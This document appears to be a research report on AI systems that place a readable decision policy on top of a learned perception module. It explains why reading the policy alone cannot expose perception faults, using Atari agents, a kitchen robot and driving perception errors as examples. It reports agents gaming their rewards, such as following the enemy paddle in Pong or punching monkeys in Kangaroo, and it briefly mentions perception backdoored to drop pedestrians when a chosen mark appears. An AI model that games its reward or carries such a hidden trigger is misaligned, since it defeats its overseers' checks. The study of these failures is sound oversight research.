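# Hidden misalignment in the perception module beneath a readable policy

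## A readable policy on top of a learned perception module

Many automated systems that act on camera images, medical scans or sensor readings make each decision in two steps. A perception module, usually a neural network, turns the raw input into a short list of named features, such as "pedestrian present" or "red light present". A policy then turns those features into an action. Developers train the perception module on examples, which produces too many numerical parameters for anyone to follow one by one. The policy can be much simpler, such as a decision tree, a rule list or a small linear formula, whose steps a person can trace by hand.

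The split appeals to people who are accountable for what such systems do. An overseer (the person or body that judges the system by reading the policy and the reported features) can check the policy before the system is used and see a stated reason for each action afterwards. But the system may still be misaligned, meaning its behaviour serves or tracks something other than what its designers intended, and the fault may lie in the perception module, which the overseer cannot read.

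### The design and its notation

In symbols, the design is:

x → g → ĉ → f → a

The perception module g takes the raw input x and outputs ĉ ("c-hat"), a list of feature values. The readable policy f turns ĉ into the action a, so the system computes a = f(g(x)). The true values of the same features, written c, appear nowhere in that computation. If a pedestrian in a dark coat steps onto the road at night, the true value of "pedestrian present" is 1 regardless of what g outputs.

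Versions of this design appear in several fields. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) describes it in systems that learn by trial and reward, where a "recognition policy" extracts features from an image and a "decision policy" picks the action. Both parts are usually neural networks. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a robot system whose second part is readable. It gives each camera image a score between 0 and 1 for each named condition, such as whether a door is open or an object is inside a container. A decision tree tests those scores one at a time to select the robot's next skill, and a separate controller carries it out. The robot heats bread and brews coffee this way. The system was built partly to help diagnose errors, because when a robot with an opaque policy picks the wrong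 skill, its operators struggle to tell bad perception from bad decision logic.

Somebody also has to choose the features. Practitioners normally do this by hand, according to *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026), which proposes a criterion for automating the choice. Under this criterion, a feature is relevant to the decision if removing it would make the system confuse states that call for different actions. For instance, without the feature "red light present", the policy can't distinguish an empty junction with a red light from one with a green light.

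Most of these systems run in a closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop as four equations. With the letters used here and a subscript t for the time step, they are:

- sensing: xₜ = sensor(sₜ, eₜ), where s is the true state of the world and e stands for conditions such as the light
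- perception: ĉₜ = g(xₜ)
- policy: aₜ = f(ĉₜ)
- dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = dynamics(sₜ, aₜ)

Peper and colleagues treat the last two equations as known and the first two as black boxes. A car that fails to brake at one step is closer to the obstacle at the next, so its camera then records an image that it would not have recorded if the car had braked. A fixed set of test photographs does not capture this effect of the car's actions on later images.

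### What makes a policy readable

The running example is the rule "stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present", from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to systems that join neural networks to explicit logic. Two yes-or-no features give four possible inputs. Three lead to "stop" and one to "go", so an overseer can check the whole policy in a few seconds.

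The usual terms for this come from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. Lipton points out that decomposability requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable. The stop rule is therefore decomposable only if "pedestrian" is a quantity the overseer understands.

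A policy can be a tree or a rule list and still be hard to read. Lipton observed that a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) usefully distinguishes following the computation of one action from reading the entire policy. A large tree may be easy to follow for one action but hard to read in full, because any single decision visits only one path from root to leaf.

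Tree size is a practical problem. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) converted trained neural policies into trees of up to 1,024 leaves (end points that each name an action), then cut the trees back while re-running them to measure the loss. On a simulated spacecraft landing, the full tree earned an average reward of 236.5, and a version with 32 leaves earned 206.4. The reward varied so much between runs (by more than 90 points either way) that the difference is hard to interpret, but a person could plausibly read the smaller tree. Ringer and Tokic counted leaves rather than testing this on people, and they acknowledge that the count may be a poor guide to human understanding.

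Most of this evidence concerns policies that receive clean inputs. A simulator gives the policy exact positions and speeds, and for Atari games Kohler and colleagues replaced the screen's pixels with a list of the objects on it. This is a reasonable way to study f, but a car or a robot has no such list and must get its features from g.

### Concept bottleneck models

The standard way to build g and f together is the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then decides from those predictions alone. ("Concept" and "feature" mean the same thing here.) The idea is older, but its current form comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020). They used it to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also used it to identify 200 species of bird from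 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour.

"Bottleneck" means that the final prediction depends on the image only through the predicted concepts, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) puts it. Some later designs drop this property. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes models with a bypass, in which f receives a second, unlabelled summary of the image alongside ĉ. Designers add the bypass because the list of concepts is often incomplete, which lowers accuracy. With a bypass, a is no longer a function of ĉ alone, and an overseer who reads only the named features misses some of f's inputs.

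A bottleneck alone does not make f readable. In the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, f was a small three-layer neural network, while in their bird model it was one weighted sum per species. Wen and colleagues used a decision tree for f.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) defines two forms in which features can cross the bottleneck. Soft features are scores between 0 and 1. Hard features are the same scores converted to 0 or 1 at a cutoff of 0.5, so f receives only yes or no. A pedestrian score of 0.62 stays 0.62 as a soft feature but becomes 1 as a hard feature. Hard features usually reduce accuracy somewhat, but they close off a channel for leakage, which is information in a reported feature that its true value does not contain. The tree in Wen and colleagues' robot compares each soft feature with a threshold set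 in training.

The bottleneck also lets an overseer replace a reported feature with her own value and recompute f. If the "pedestrian" is a figure on a poster, she can set that feature to 0, and the stop rule then gives "go" if there is no red light. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the true values from the data. On the x-rays, correcting two features cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On the bird task, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 features to halve the error when they picked them at random, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain ones.

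Koh and colleagues give two cautions about the method. First, an intervention changes a value inside the model, not in the world, so it shows how f responds to "pedestrian = 0" but not how the street would differ without the pedestrian. Second, the intervention is valid only to the extent that ĉ aligns with c.

### Three ways to train the two parts

How closely ĉ matches c depends partly on training. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes that use two measures of error. L_concept measures how far the reported features are from their labels, and L_task measures how far the final output is from the correct one.

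In *independent* training, developers fit g to the feature labels and, separately, fit f to the true features c. The two parts meet only when the system runs. In *sequential* training they fit g first in the same way, freeze it, and then fit f to the features that g actually reports. In *joint* training they fit both parts at once, to make this sum as small as possible:

λ·L_concept + L_task

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily training penalizes a wrong feature relative to a wrong output. At λ = 0 wrong features carry no penalty, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network whose middle-layer units happen to have names. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. At values in between, g can distort the features to improve the final output, and a smaller λ penalizes that distortion less.

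Koh and colleagues reported these errors on held-out data:

| Scheme | What f learns from | X-ray grading (typical error, scale 0–3) | Bird identification (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true features | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | reported features, g frozen | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | reported features, g still changing | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | no feature labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

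The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays. It lowered accuracy on the birds by several points, but joint training recovered more than half of that loss. The joint model's bird features were no less accurate by the usual measure, with 3.1% wrong compared with 3.4% under the other two schemes. This measure cannot show whether the gain came from better features or from features that had come to serve a second function.

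Interventions are a sharper test. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ at only 0.01 and then replaced its reported features with the true ones, its error rose slightly. A policy that does worse with the true features has come to depend on something else in ĉ. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) drew this conclusion more generally and questioned joint training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains that independent training keeps the features closest to their human meaning, but f learns from perfect features and then has to work with noisy ones.

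Researchers still use joint objectives. Wen and colleagues train their robot's features on L_concept plus a weighted term for predicting the correct skill, then fit the decision tree to the finished features. (Their λ multiplies the skill term, so a large value there has the opposite effect.) An overseer cannot tell from reading the tree that the skill term was used. Their feature labels come from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, rather than from people. When engineers write f by hand, as with the stop rule, they sometimes supply no feature labels and train g only on whether the final action was right.

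### What reading the policy proves

The overseer can see the rules in f, the values in ĉ for each case, and how those values lead to the action, but not how g got from pixels to features or which part of the image affected a score. She may have an accuracy figure from a test set, but Koh and colleagues warn that a model that relies on accidental correlations can score well if the test set is skewed. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, add that measuring accuracy on labelled features does not detect leakage.

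Hüyük and colleagues give a toy calculation for a world of three states, only one of which gives a reward. With perfect recognition, the best policy earns a long-run value of 4.263. If recognition returns a random state one time in ten, the best achievable value falls to 3.992. The best decision rule is the same in both cases, so someone who reads it cannot tell which of the two systems she is overseeing.

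Suppose she has read the stop rule and approves of it. She has established that the car stops if ĉ contains "pedestrian = 1", but she wanted to know that it stops if there is a pedestrian on the road. For that, she also needs to know that g reports pedestrians when they are there, which she cannot learn by studying f. Reading the rule proves only that if the reported features are true and their names describe them correctly, the action follows for the stated reason.

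Both parts of the "if" are needed. When ĉ equals c on a given occasion, the action is the one the rule prescribes for the real situation, but the stated reason can still be wrong. For example, a "red light" feature that actually responds to queues of stationary cars will often be correct at red lights. The car will stop there because of the queue, even though the stated reason is the red light.

In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, Bembenek and Murray (2024) make the same point with a network that reads two handwritten digits and passes them to an exact adder. The adder's output is provably at least as large as either of its inputs. This proof extends to the handwritten digits only if the network reads them correctly; otherwise it covers only the digits as "perceived". A network that reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s still returns the right answer, 8, but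 its explanation, 4 + 4, is false.

Engineers who verify safety-critical systems routinely use conditionals of this kind. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they state assumptions about one component and prove that the rest of the system is safe if those assumptions hold. Peper and colleagues identify the assumptions as the weak point, because a vision system that met them in testing may violate them in a new environment. In a closed loop, the assumptions have to hold at every step.

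The condition can fail in four ways. Perception may report something false, such as an empty road when a person is on it. A feature may have come to mean something other than its name, so that "red light" also responds to pedestrians and the car correctly stops for them, but for the wrong reason. A feature's score may carry extra information, so that its exact size affects the action in ways the feature's name does not explain. Or someone may tamper with g, for example by training it to omit pedestrians whenever a chosen mark appears in the image.

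The text of f is identical in all four cases. Is reading f enough to oversee the whole system? If not, what would an overseer need to know about g, and how could she learn it?

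## What reading the policy reveals when perception is accurate

When the reported features are accurate, reading the policy can expose faults that don't show in the system's score or visible behaviour. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) provides the clearest demonstration. It describes Atari-playing systems called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) and reports the discovery that one of them had learned to play Pong by following the wrong object.

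### From screen to decision tree

A SCoBot picks each move in three stages. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, and current and previous position. A relation extractor then applies fixed formulas to the list, for example to calculate the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. Finally, an action selector chooses the move. The object extractor corresponds to g and the action selector to f. People write the relation formulas in advance, so an overseer can read those too.

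The relations help because an ordinary decision tree tests one number at a time. Whether the ball is above the paddle depends on two positions, and a tree that receives only raw positions needs many thresholds to approximate the comparison. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine games. Neural action selectors did much worse on only one, since a network can compute the relations internally.

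Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network by trial and reward over 20 million frames of play, then distilled it into a tree by training the tree to imitate it. The distillation algorithm, VIPER, lets the current tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to everything recorded so far. It gives more weight to situations where a bad move would lose a lot of reward.

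The resulting trees scored about as well as ordinary agents (neural networks that go straight from pixels to moves) on all nine games, and somewhat better on five. An overseer can also follow each decision. In Skiing, for example, the tree once steered right because the signed horizontal distance between the player and the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

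In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a good player follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision for one moment of play and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's, so the tree was largely ignoring the ball.

This worked because the game's code makes the enemy paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6%, and the rank correlations were 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall). The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the enemy paddle the more reliable guide.

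Ordinary agents had the same fault, but the usual way of inspecting them had hidden it. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sound play. When Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy paddle invisible but left it in the game, both the ordinary agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. The maps had correctly shown that the enemy paddle mattered, but not that the agents were using it as a stand-in for the ball.

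To repair the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from its features and retrained it. The new agent could play with the enemy visible or hidden. In ordinary Pong, where the maximum score is 21, it averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the faulty version. This difference is well within the variation between runs, so testing on the ordinary game would not have distinguished the two agents.

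This example strongly supports readable policies, but the enemy paddle's reported position was accurate and correctly named. The fault was in f, where a reader could find it. If a learned perception module had instead estimated the ball's height from the enemy paddle, since the two nearly always agree, the tree would contain a reasonable test on "ball height", and the agent would still fail when the enemy disappeared.

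A readable design does not stop an agent from learning such shortcuts either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory, mostly to make them easier. For example, one version of Pong freezes the enemy whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every kind of agent did worse than on the original games. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. Human players adapted far better. A readable tree gives an overseer the chance to find a shortcut, but she still has to look for it and test her suspicion by changing the game.

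### Repairing the reward and editing the program

In Kangaroo, the fault came from the reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the retrained SCoBots completed the level every time. The unguided SCoBots and the ordinary agents did not complete it.

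Named features made this repair easy to write, because the extra reward is a formula over the extracted positions. Both the policy and the repair therefore depend on accurate perception. If the extractor put the joey in the wrong place, the policy would act on the wrong position, and the training meant to correct it would use that same position to calculate the reward.

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) produced policies that people can edit as text. Their method, INTERPRETER, also starts from a trained neural agent. It removes features that never change, fits ten trees in succession, each to a larger record of play, then keeps the best tree and translates it into a Python program of if-else statements. Each test can use one feature or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the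 paddle's. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the neural agents on six of eight Atari games, but no single program of that size did so on Tennis.

The Pong program used the enemy's height in one of its six tests. Kohler and colleagues replaced that height with the ball's, without retraining anything. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer did worse when the enemy stood still after returning the ball.

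The manual for Seaquest tells players to rescue divers with a submarine, but the agents had learned to shoot enemies, which is what the game rewards. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the policy, telling the agent to move up whenever the feature list contains a diver. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The new line depends on the diver feature being accurate, so if perception kept reporting a diver who was not there, the submarine would keep heading for the surface.

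A reader who knows the game can sometimes also tell from the list alone that a feature is missing, such as the submarine's oxygen level. Kohler and colleagues note that the agent cannot learn to act on the oxygen level if the list leaves it out.

In a user study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy above those of three other methods, including SCoBots, for how well they could understand and check it. These ratings come from specialists judging one simple game, and they do not measure how often a reader would find a fault without being told about it.

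### Objects read from the game's memory

In these experiments, SCoBots and INTERPRETER both used OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects and their positions from the game's memory, so neither had to recognize anything in an image. Delfosse and colleagues describe OCAtari as "quasi-perfect". In effect, ĉ was equal to c, so the experiments show what reading f can achieve when perception is accurate.

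Delfosse and colleagues ran one test with worse perception. They made the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. They based these figures on a learned detector's performance. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo.

This is encouraging, but the agents in the test used neural action selectors, so the test doesn't show how well the readable version, with decision trees, would have performed. A tree may be more fragile because it switches branches at sharp thresholds, where an error of a few pixels can change the move. Relations also combine the errors of the positions they compare. If two positions each have an independent error of 3 pixels, the distance between them has an error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 pixels.

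Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones because they rarely persist. If an extractor misses the ball independently in 5% of frames, the next frame usually corrects the mistake, and three misses in a row occur only about once in 8,000 tries. An extractor with the same overall accuracy that cannot detect the ball against one part of the background will miss it for as long as the ball stays there.

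Raman and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this point. They measure how different two states are by the largest gap, over all actions, between an action's long-run value in one state and its value in the other. An empty road and a road with a pedestrian would be far apart by this measure, since driving on is fine in one and disastrous in the other. They show that if an adversary can choose where the errors fall, even near-perfect feature predictors can produce identical outputs for the two states that differ most, so the policy has to treat them alike. Errors could also fall this way without anyone choosing them, since high average accuracy does not rule it out.

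Their experiments also show that how accurate the features must be depends on the task. With features that were 95% accurate, small neural policies scored 93 out of 100 in MiniGrid, a grid world with a key and a door. The same accuracy was not enough for near-optimal play in Pong or for good dosing in a simulation of diabetes treatment.

### Readable policies on learned perception

A few projects have since put readable policies on top of learned perception. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built the first SCoBots of this kind in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. Their extractor learns without labels to find objects in the image, sorts them into types by appearance and tracks them between frames. A neural action selector learns from the extractor's output, and an algorithm then converts the selector into if-then rules that vote on each move.

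The table gives average scores for the setting in which the rules did best with learned objects:

| Action selector | Objects | Pong (maximum 21) | Boxing (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | true | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules | true | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Neural network | learned | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | learned | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the rules scored almost as well with learned objects as with true ones. But this result comes from the best of four settings, and in the other three the rules had negative scores with learned objects. In Boxing, their score fell by over 40% with learned objects, and Grandien and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate from one module to the next. For Skiing, they tested only the extractor, which mistook many of the trees for the player.

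The policies were also harder to read. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their policies contain many rules with long conditions, and that rules recommending different moves can apply at the same time. This seems to be mainly a problem with how they extracted the rules, because later systems with learned perception have much more compact policies.

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one such system, iTRACE. One general-purpose AI model chooses the features, and another writes code to calculate them from images segmented by a separate tool. A small network then learns to reproduce the code's output around 20,000 times faster. In Skiing, a grid world and a highway simulation, decision trees using these features scored close to an ordinary network working from raw images.

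The small network agreed with the code more than 95% of the time on most yes-or-no features. That figure measures agreement between the two programs, not how often either matched the true state of the game. If the code mistakes a decoration for the skier, a perfect copy will too. Some of the labelled example images used to write the Skiing code contain such errors, including one that labels the skier as decoration. The trees' good scores suggest that the features were useful, but the features could still have been inaccurate.

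The robot built by Wen and colleagues is the most realistic case, because its tree works from camera images of a physical workspace. They measured how much of each task the system completed before choosing its first wrong skill. With features from both the previous and current steps, the tree averaged 95% for putting away fruit and snacks, 85% for heating bread, 95% for serving cola and 37% for brewing coffee. A vision-language model that picked the skills directly scored 43%, 68%, 20% and 5% on the same tasks.

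The policy stayed fairly readable. An average decision took from 3.2 tests for the fruit and snacks to 5.8 for the coffee, and the full trees ranged from 8 decision points for the fruit and snacks to about 55 for the coffee. When Wen and colleagues trained the features on cruder labels, perception got worse, and the trees made more mistakes and grew considerably larger, which made them harder to read.

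Even the better labels were biased, because Wen and colleagues told the model that produced them to answer 0, meaning "absent", whenever it was uncertain. This is a reasonable way to avoid labeling objects that aren't there, but it can teach the perception module to under-report things that are hard to see. In a kitchen, that may cause a wrong move with a microwave door, but if the label is "pedestrian present", it could cause a collision.

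One of the robot's mistakes shows how much an overseer can learn from reading the policy when perception is imperfect. The bread was already inside the microwave, but the tree selected opening the door instead of closing it. Its path led to a test on "bread inside microwave", where the score was 0.555 and the threshold was 0.578. When Wen and colleagues changed the score to 1, the tree selected the correct action. They had to look at the scene to know that the bread was inside. They attribute the mistake to a score that was too low, but the same score would have counted as "yes" with an ordinary cutoff of 0.5, so the tree's threshold could equally be to blame.

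## How perception errors become wrong actions

Hüyük and colleagues divide the blame for mistakes, such as the robot's at the microwave, between g and f by measuring how much reward a system loses because of each. Their method works where someone can calculate the best possible policy or train a good approximation to it.

### Recognition regret and decision regret

Let V(g, f) be the long-run value that a system earns with perception module g and policy f, where later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Regret is the gap between this value and the highest value that any pair of modules could earn. Hüyük and colleagues split it into two parts, where g′ and f′ stand for any possible module:

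- recognition regret = max V(g′, f′) − max V(g, f′)
- decision regret = max V(g, f′) − V(g, f)

Recognition regret is the value the system would lose because of the perception module g even with the best possible policy for g's output. Decision regret is the additional value it loses because its policy f is not that best policy. Total regret is the sum of the two.

Their three-state world, mentioned earlier, shows how the sums work. The states are 0, 1 and 2, and only state 2 pays a reward, of 1. The right move leads from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 1. A wrong move in any state leads to state 0. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. If w is the chance of a wrong move in states 0 and 1, and u is the chance in state 2, then the values of starting in each state satisfy:

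- v₀ = 0.9 × [w·v₀ + (1 − w)·v₁]
- v₁ = 0.9 × [w·v₀ + (1 − w)·v₂]
- v₂ = 1 + 0.9 × [u·v₀ + (1 − u)·v₁]

With no wrong moves, v₀ is 4.263, the optimal value.

Now suppose g reports a random state one time in ten. States 0 and 1 require the same action, so confusing them does no harm. In either state, only a false report of "2" causes a wrong move, so w = 0.1 × ⅓ = 1/30. In state 2, a report of "0" or "1" causes a wrong move, so u = 1/15. The value falls to 3.992, and the recognition regret is 0.271.

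Suppose that f also picks its action at random one time in ten. Half of those random actions are wrong, which adds 1/20 to each chance and gives w = 1/12 and u = 7/60. The value is then 3.680, and the decision regret is 0.312. (Adding the chances slightly overstates the errors, because a random action replaces the rule's action. The exact value is about 3.705.)

By reading the policy, an overseer could find only the fault in f, although the one in g costs almost as much.

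### Features with too much or too little information

Hüyük and colleagues used the same split to study agents that do well in training and badly in new conditions. They froze an agent's perception, retrained only its policy in the new conditions, and counted the value this recovered as decision regret. They then compared the result with an agent whose two parts had both trained in the new conditions, and counted the remaining gap as recognition regret.

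Two kinds of perception features can cause a policy to fail. *Over-specific* features contain what the policy needs, plus irrelevant details that change from one setting to another. *Under-specific* features lack something the policy needs and contain a stand-in that happened to work in training.

One test used small mazes in MiniGrid. In training, the colour of the key and door gave away the door's position: red meant north, green meant centre and blue meant south. In the new mazes they were always grey. The other test used a version of Pong that played out identically every time, with a progress bar counting the frames and decorative images beside the game. An agent could win in training by timing its moves from the bar, without looking at the ball. Hüyük and colleagues controlled what each agent could learn by hiding parts of the image. The table gives regret on a scale where 1 is the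 maximum:

| What the agent received | What changed | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, complete image | colours | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze, true door hidden among false ones | colours | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Maze, colours removed | colours | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pong, game and decorations | decorations | 0.642 | 0.001 | 0.641 |
| Pong, progress bar only | starting position | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 |

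All five agents had a regret of 0.07 or less in training, so the problem didn't show up in their training scores. The maze figures varied widely between runs, so the split between the two kinds of regret is only approximate there. The Pong figures are clearer. Retraining the policy alone removed nearly all of the loss when decorations had confused the agent, but most of the loss remained under any policy when perception had extracted only the frame count.

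With a readable policy, then, editing f cannot fix every fault. Shortening the feature list does not solve the problem either. When Hüyük and colleagues gave the first maze agent fewer internal features, its decision regret fell. But its perception then relied on the door's colour, and its recognition regret rose enough that the total did not improve.

### Missed detections, noise and bias

Regret measures the size of a loss but doesn't show how it came about. To study how perception errors lead to losses, engineers use *perception error models*, which describe the errors a perception module makes without describing the module. In this report's notation, ĉ = c + ε, where ε is the error. A simulator already contains the true state c, so engineers can add errors with realistic statistics and pass the result to f without generating any images.

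*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommended this approach for virtual testing, partly because standard accuracy metrics are weak evidence of how well a car will drive. In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues fitted such models to recorded driving data and used them to compare cars with cameras, laser sensors (lidar) or both.

*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models three kinds of perception error. A missed detection is a failure to detect something that is there. Noise is random error that changes at every step. Bias is error that persists in one direction, such as a distance estimate that is always too large.

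The three errors affect the output of a threshold rule in different ways. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) uses a braking rule of this kind to study when better perception helps. The rule considers only objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide in front of the car. It calculates how hard the car must brake to stop 2 metres behind the object that demands the most braking. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives thresholds for this kind of rule. The car brakes hard if the required deceleration is at least 3.5 m/s², slows down if it is at least 1.0 m/s² but below 3.5 m/s², and otherwise keeps its speed.

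For a stationary object at distance d and a car travelling at speed v, the required deceleration is v² / (2(d − 2)). At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car therefore starts slowing when the object is 52 metres away and brakes hard at about 16 metres.

- *Noise* matters only near a threshold. If the object is 35 metres away, an error of 3 metres either way changes nothing, because the car slows down in every case. If the object is 17 metres away and perception reports 15.5, the car brakes hard when it should only slow down.
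- *Bias* moves the threshold. If perception reports every distance as 20% too long, the car starts to slow down at 43 metres instead of 52, every time.
- *A missed detection* removes the object from the calculation. The required deceleration drops to zero, and the car keeps its speed whether the object is 50 metres away or 10.

A false detection, or phantom, has the opposite effect and can make the car brake for nothing.

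### Errors around the closed loop

In a closed loop, an error at one step also makes the next steps harder. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and a stationary object is 27 metres ahead. Stopping in time takes gentle braking of 2.0 m/s². If perception misses the object for one second, the car is 17 metres away and needs 3.3 m/s². After two seconds, it is 7 metres away and needs 10 m/s². *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) treats that value as the limit of emergency braking. The policy's rule is correct throughout, but by the time perception reports the object, the right action may no longer be enough to prevent a collision.

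Yan and colleagues simulated this kind of effect with a car that follows another. Perception lost the distance to the car in front in 40% of steps, though it still reported the relative speed. They modeled these misses as a Markov chain, with a 70% chance of a miss after another miss and a 20% chance after a successful detection. Over 200 runs, the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula, failed to settle at the desired gap, and some of its trajectories ended in the collision zone. Their own controller, designed to account for the misses, settled smoothly.

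In their simplified linear model, the test for whether the gap stays under control depends on the policy and the pattern of misses, while noise and bias affect how far the car ends up from the desired gap.

A companion paper, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), varied how often perception missed the car in front. Its settings imply misses about 11% of the time in one condition and 43% in another, with each miss lasting a quarter of a second on average. The car in front kept changing speed in both. At the lower rate, a rule-based controller kept the gap under control, although not very accurately. At the higher rate, that controller, the intelligent driver model and a learning-based controller all lost control of the gap, and there were collisions.

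The redesigned controllers coped with both rates, but they use one formula when perception works and another during a miss, so they depend on a signal that a miss is happening, which a real system may lack. A system could plausibly produce that signal for a car it was tracking a moment ago. But if perception has never detected a pedestrian, its output is the same as for an empty road.

### The same person missed every time

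As with the ball in the Atari games, how long misses last matters as much as how often they occur. Suppose perception misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car will hit her only if perception misses her in ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If perception instead detects nineteen pedestrians out of twenty in every frame and never detects the twentieth, the chance for a randomly chosen pedestrian is 5%.

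Between these extremes, misses may persist without being permanent. If a miss in one frame is followed by another 90% of the time, and the overall miss rate is still 5%, the chance of missing ten frames in a row is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.9%.

| Pattern of misses | Share of frames missed | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 90% chance that a miss continues | 5% | about 1.9% |
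| Same one person in twenty | 5% | 5% |

The average accuracy is 95% in every row, so an overseer cannot use it to tell which situation she is in, nor can she use a test set of unrelated photographs. She needs recordings that follow the same people over time, and she needs to count both the frames in which perception misses someone and the people it misses for long periods.

Real misses are often far from independent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that standard tracking software, which links detections from one moment to the next, assumes that misses are independent, but detections at nearby times are highly correlated. One reason is that the causes of a miss can persist. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) notes that the chance of detecting a pedestrian depends on how much of the person is visible, which depends on who or what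 is in the way. Someone standing behind a parked van stays hard to see for many frames.

Kaul and colleagues describe a recorded drive in which BEVFusion, a modern detector, failed to match a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. At ten labelled frames per second, that is about 160 misses in a row. Even a detector that missed half of all frames at random would do this only about once in 10⁴⁸ tries, so independent errors cannot plausibly explain the run.

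Combining several frames, the usual remedy, also fails when an error persists from frame to frame. Averaging ten frames reduces independent noise of 3 metres in a distance estimate to about 0.95 metres, but it leaves a bias of 3 metres unchanged. Likewise, waiting for a second look at a pedestrian helps only if the second look can succeed where the first failed.

### Errors that change the action

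Many perception errors, such as confusing states 0 and 1 in the three-state world, do not change what the system does. A car may fail to detect a parked van on the far side of the road and still drive correctly.

Kaul and colleagues estimated how common such errors are by calculating the braking each one would require or cause. For a missed object, they took the hardest braking needed at any moment during the miss. For a phantom, they multiplied its duration by the average braking it would cause. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h in total, even though the braking at any one moment was moderate. Across two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. That share depends on the thresholds, and the calculation uses recorded drives in which the car never reacts to the errors.

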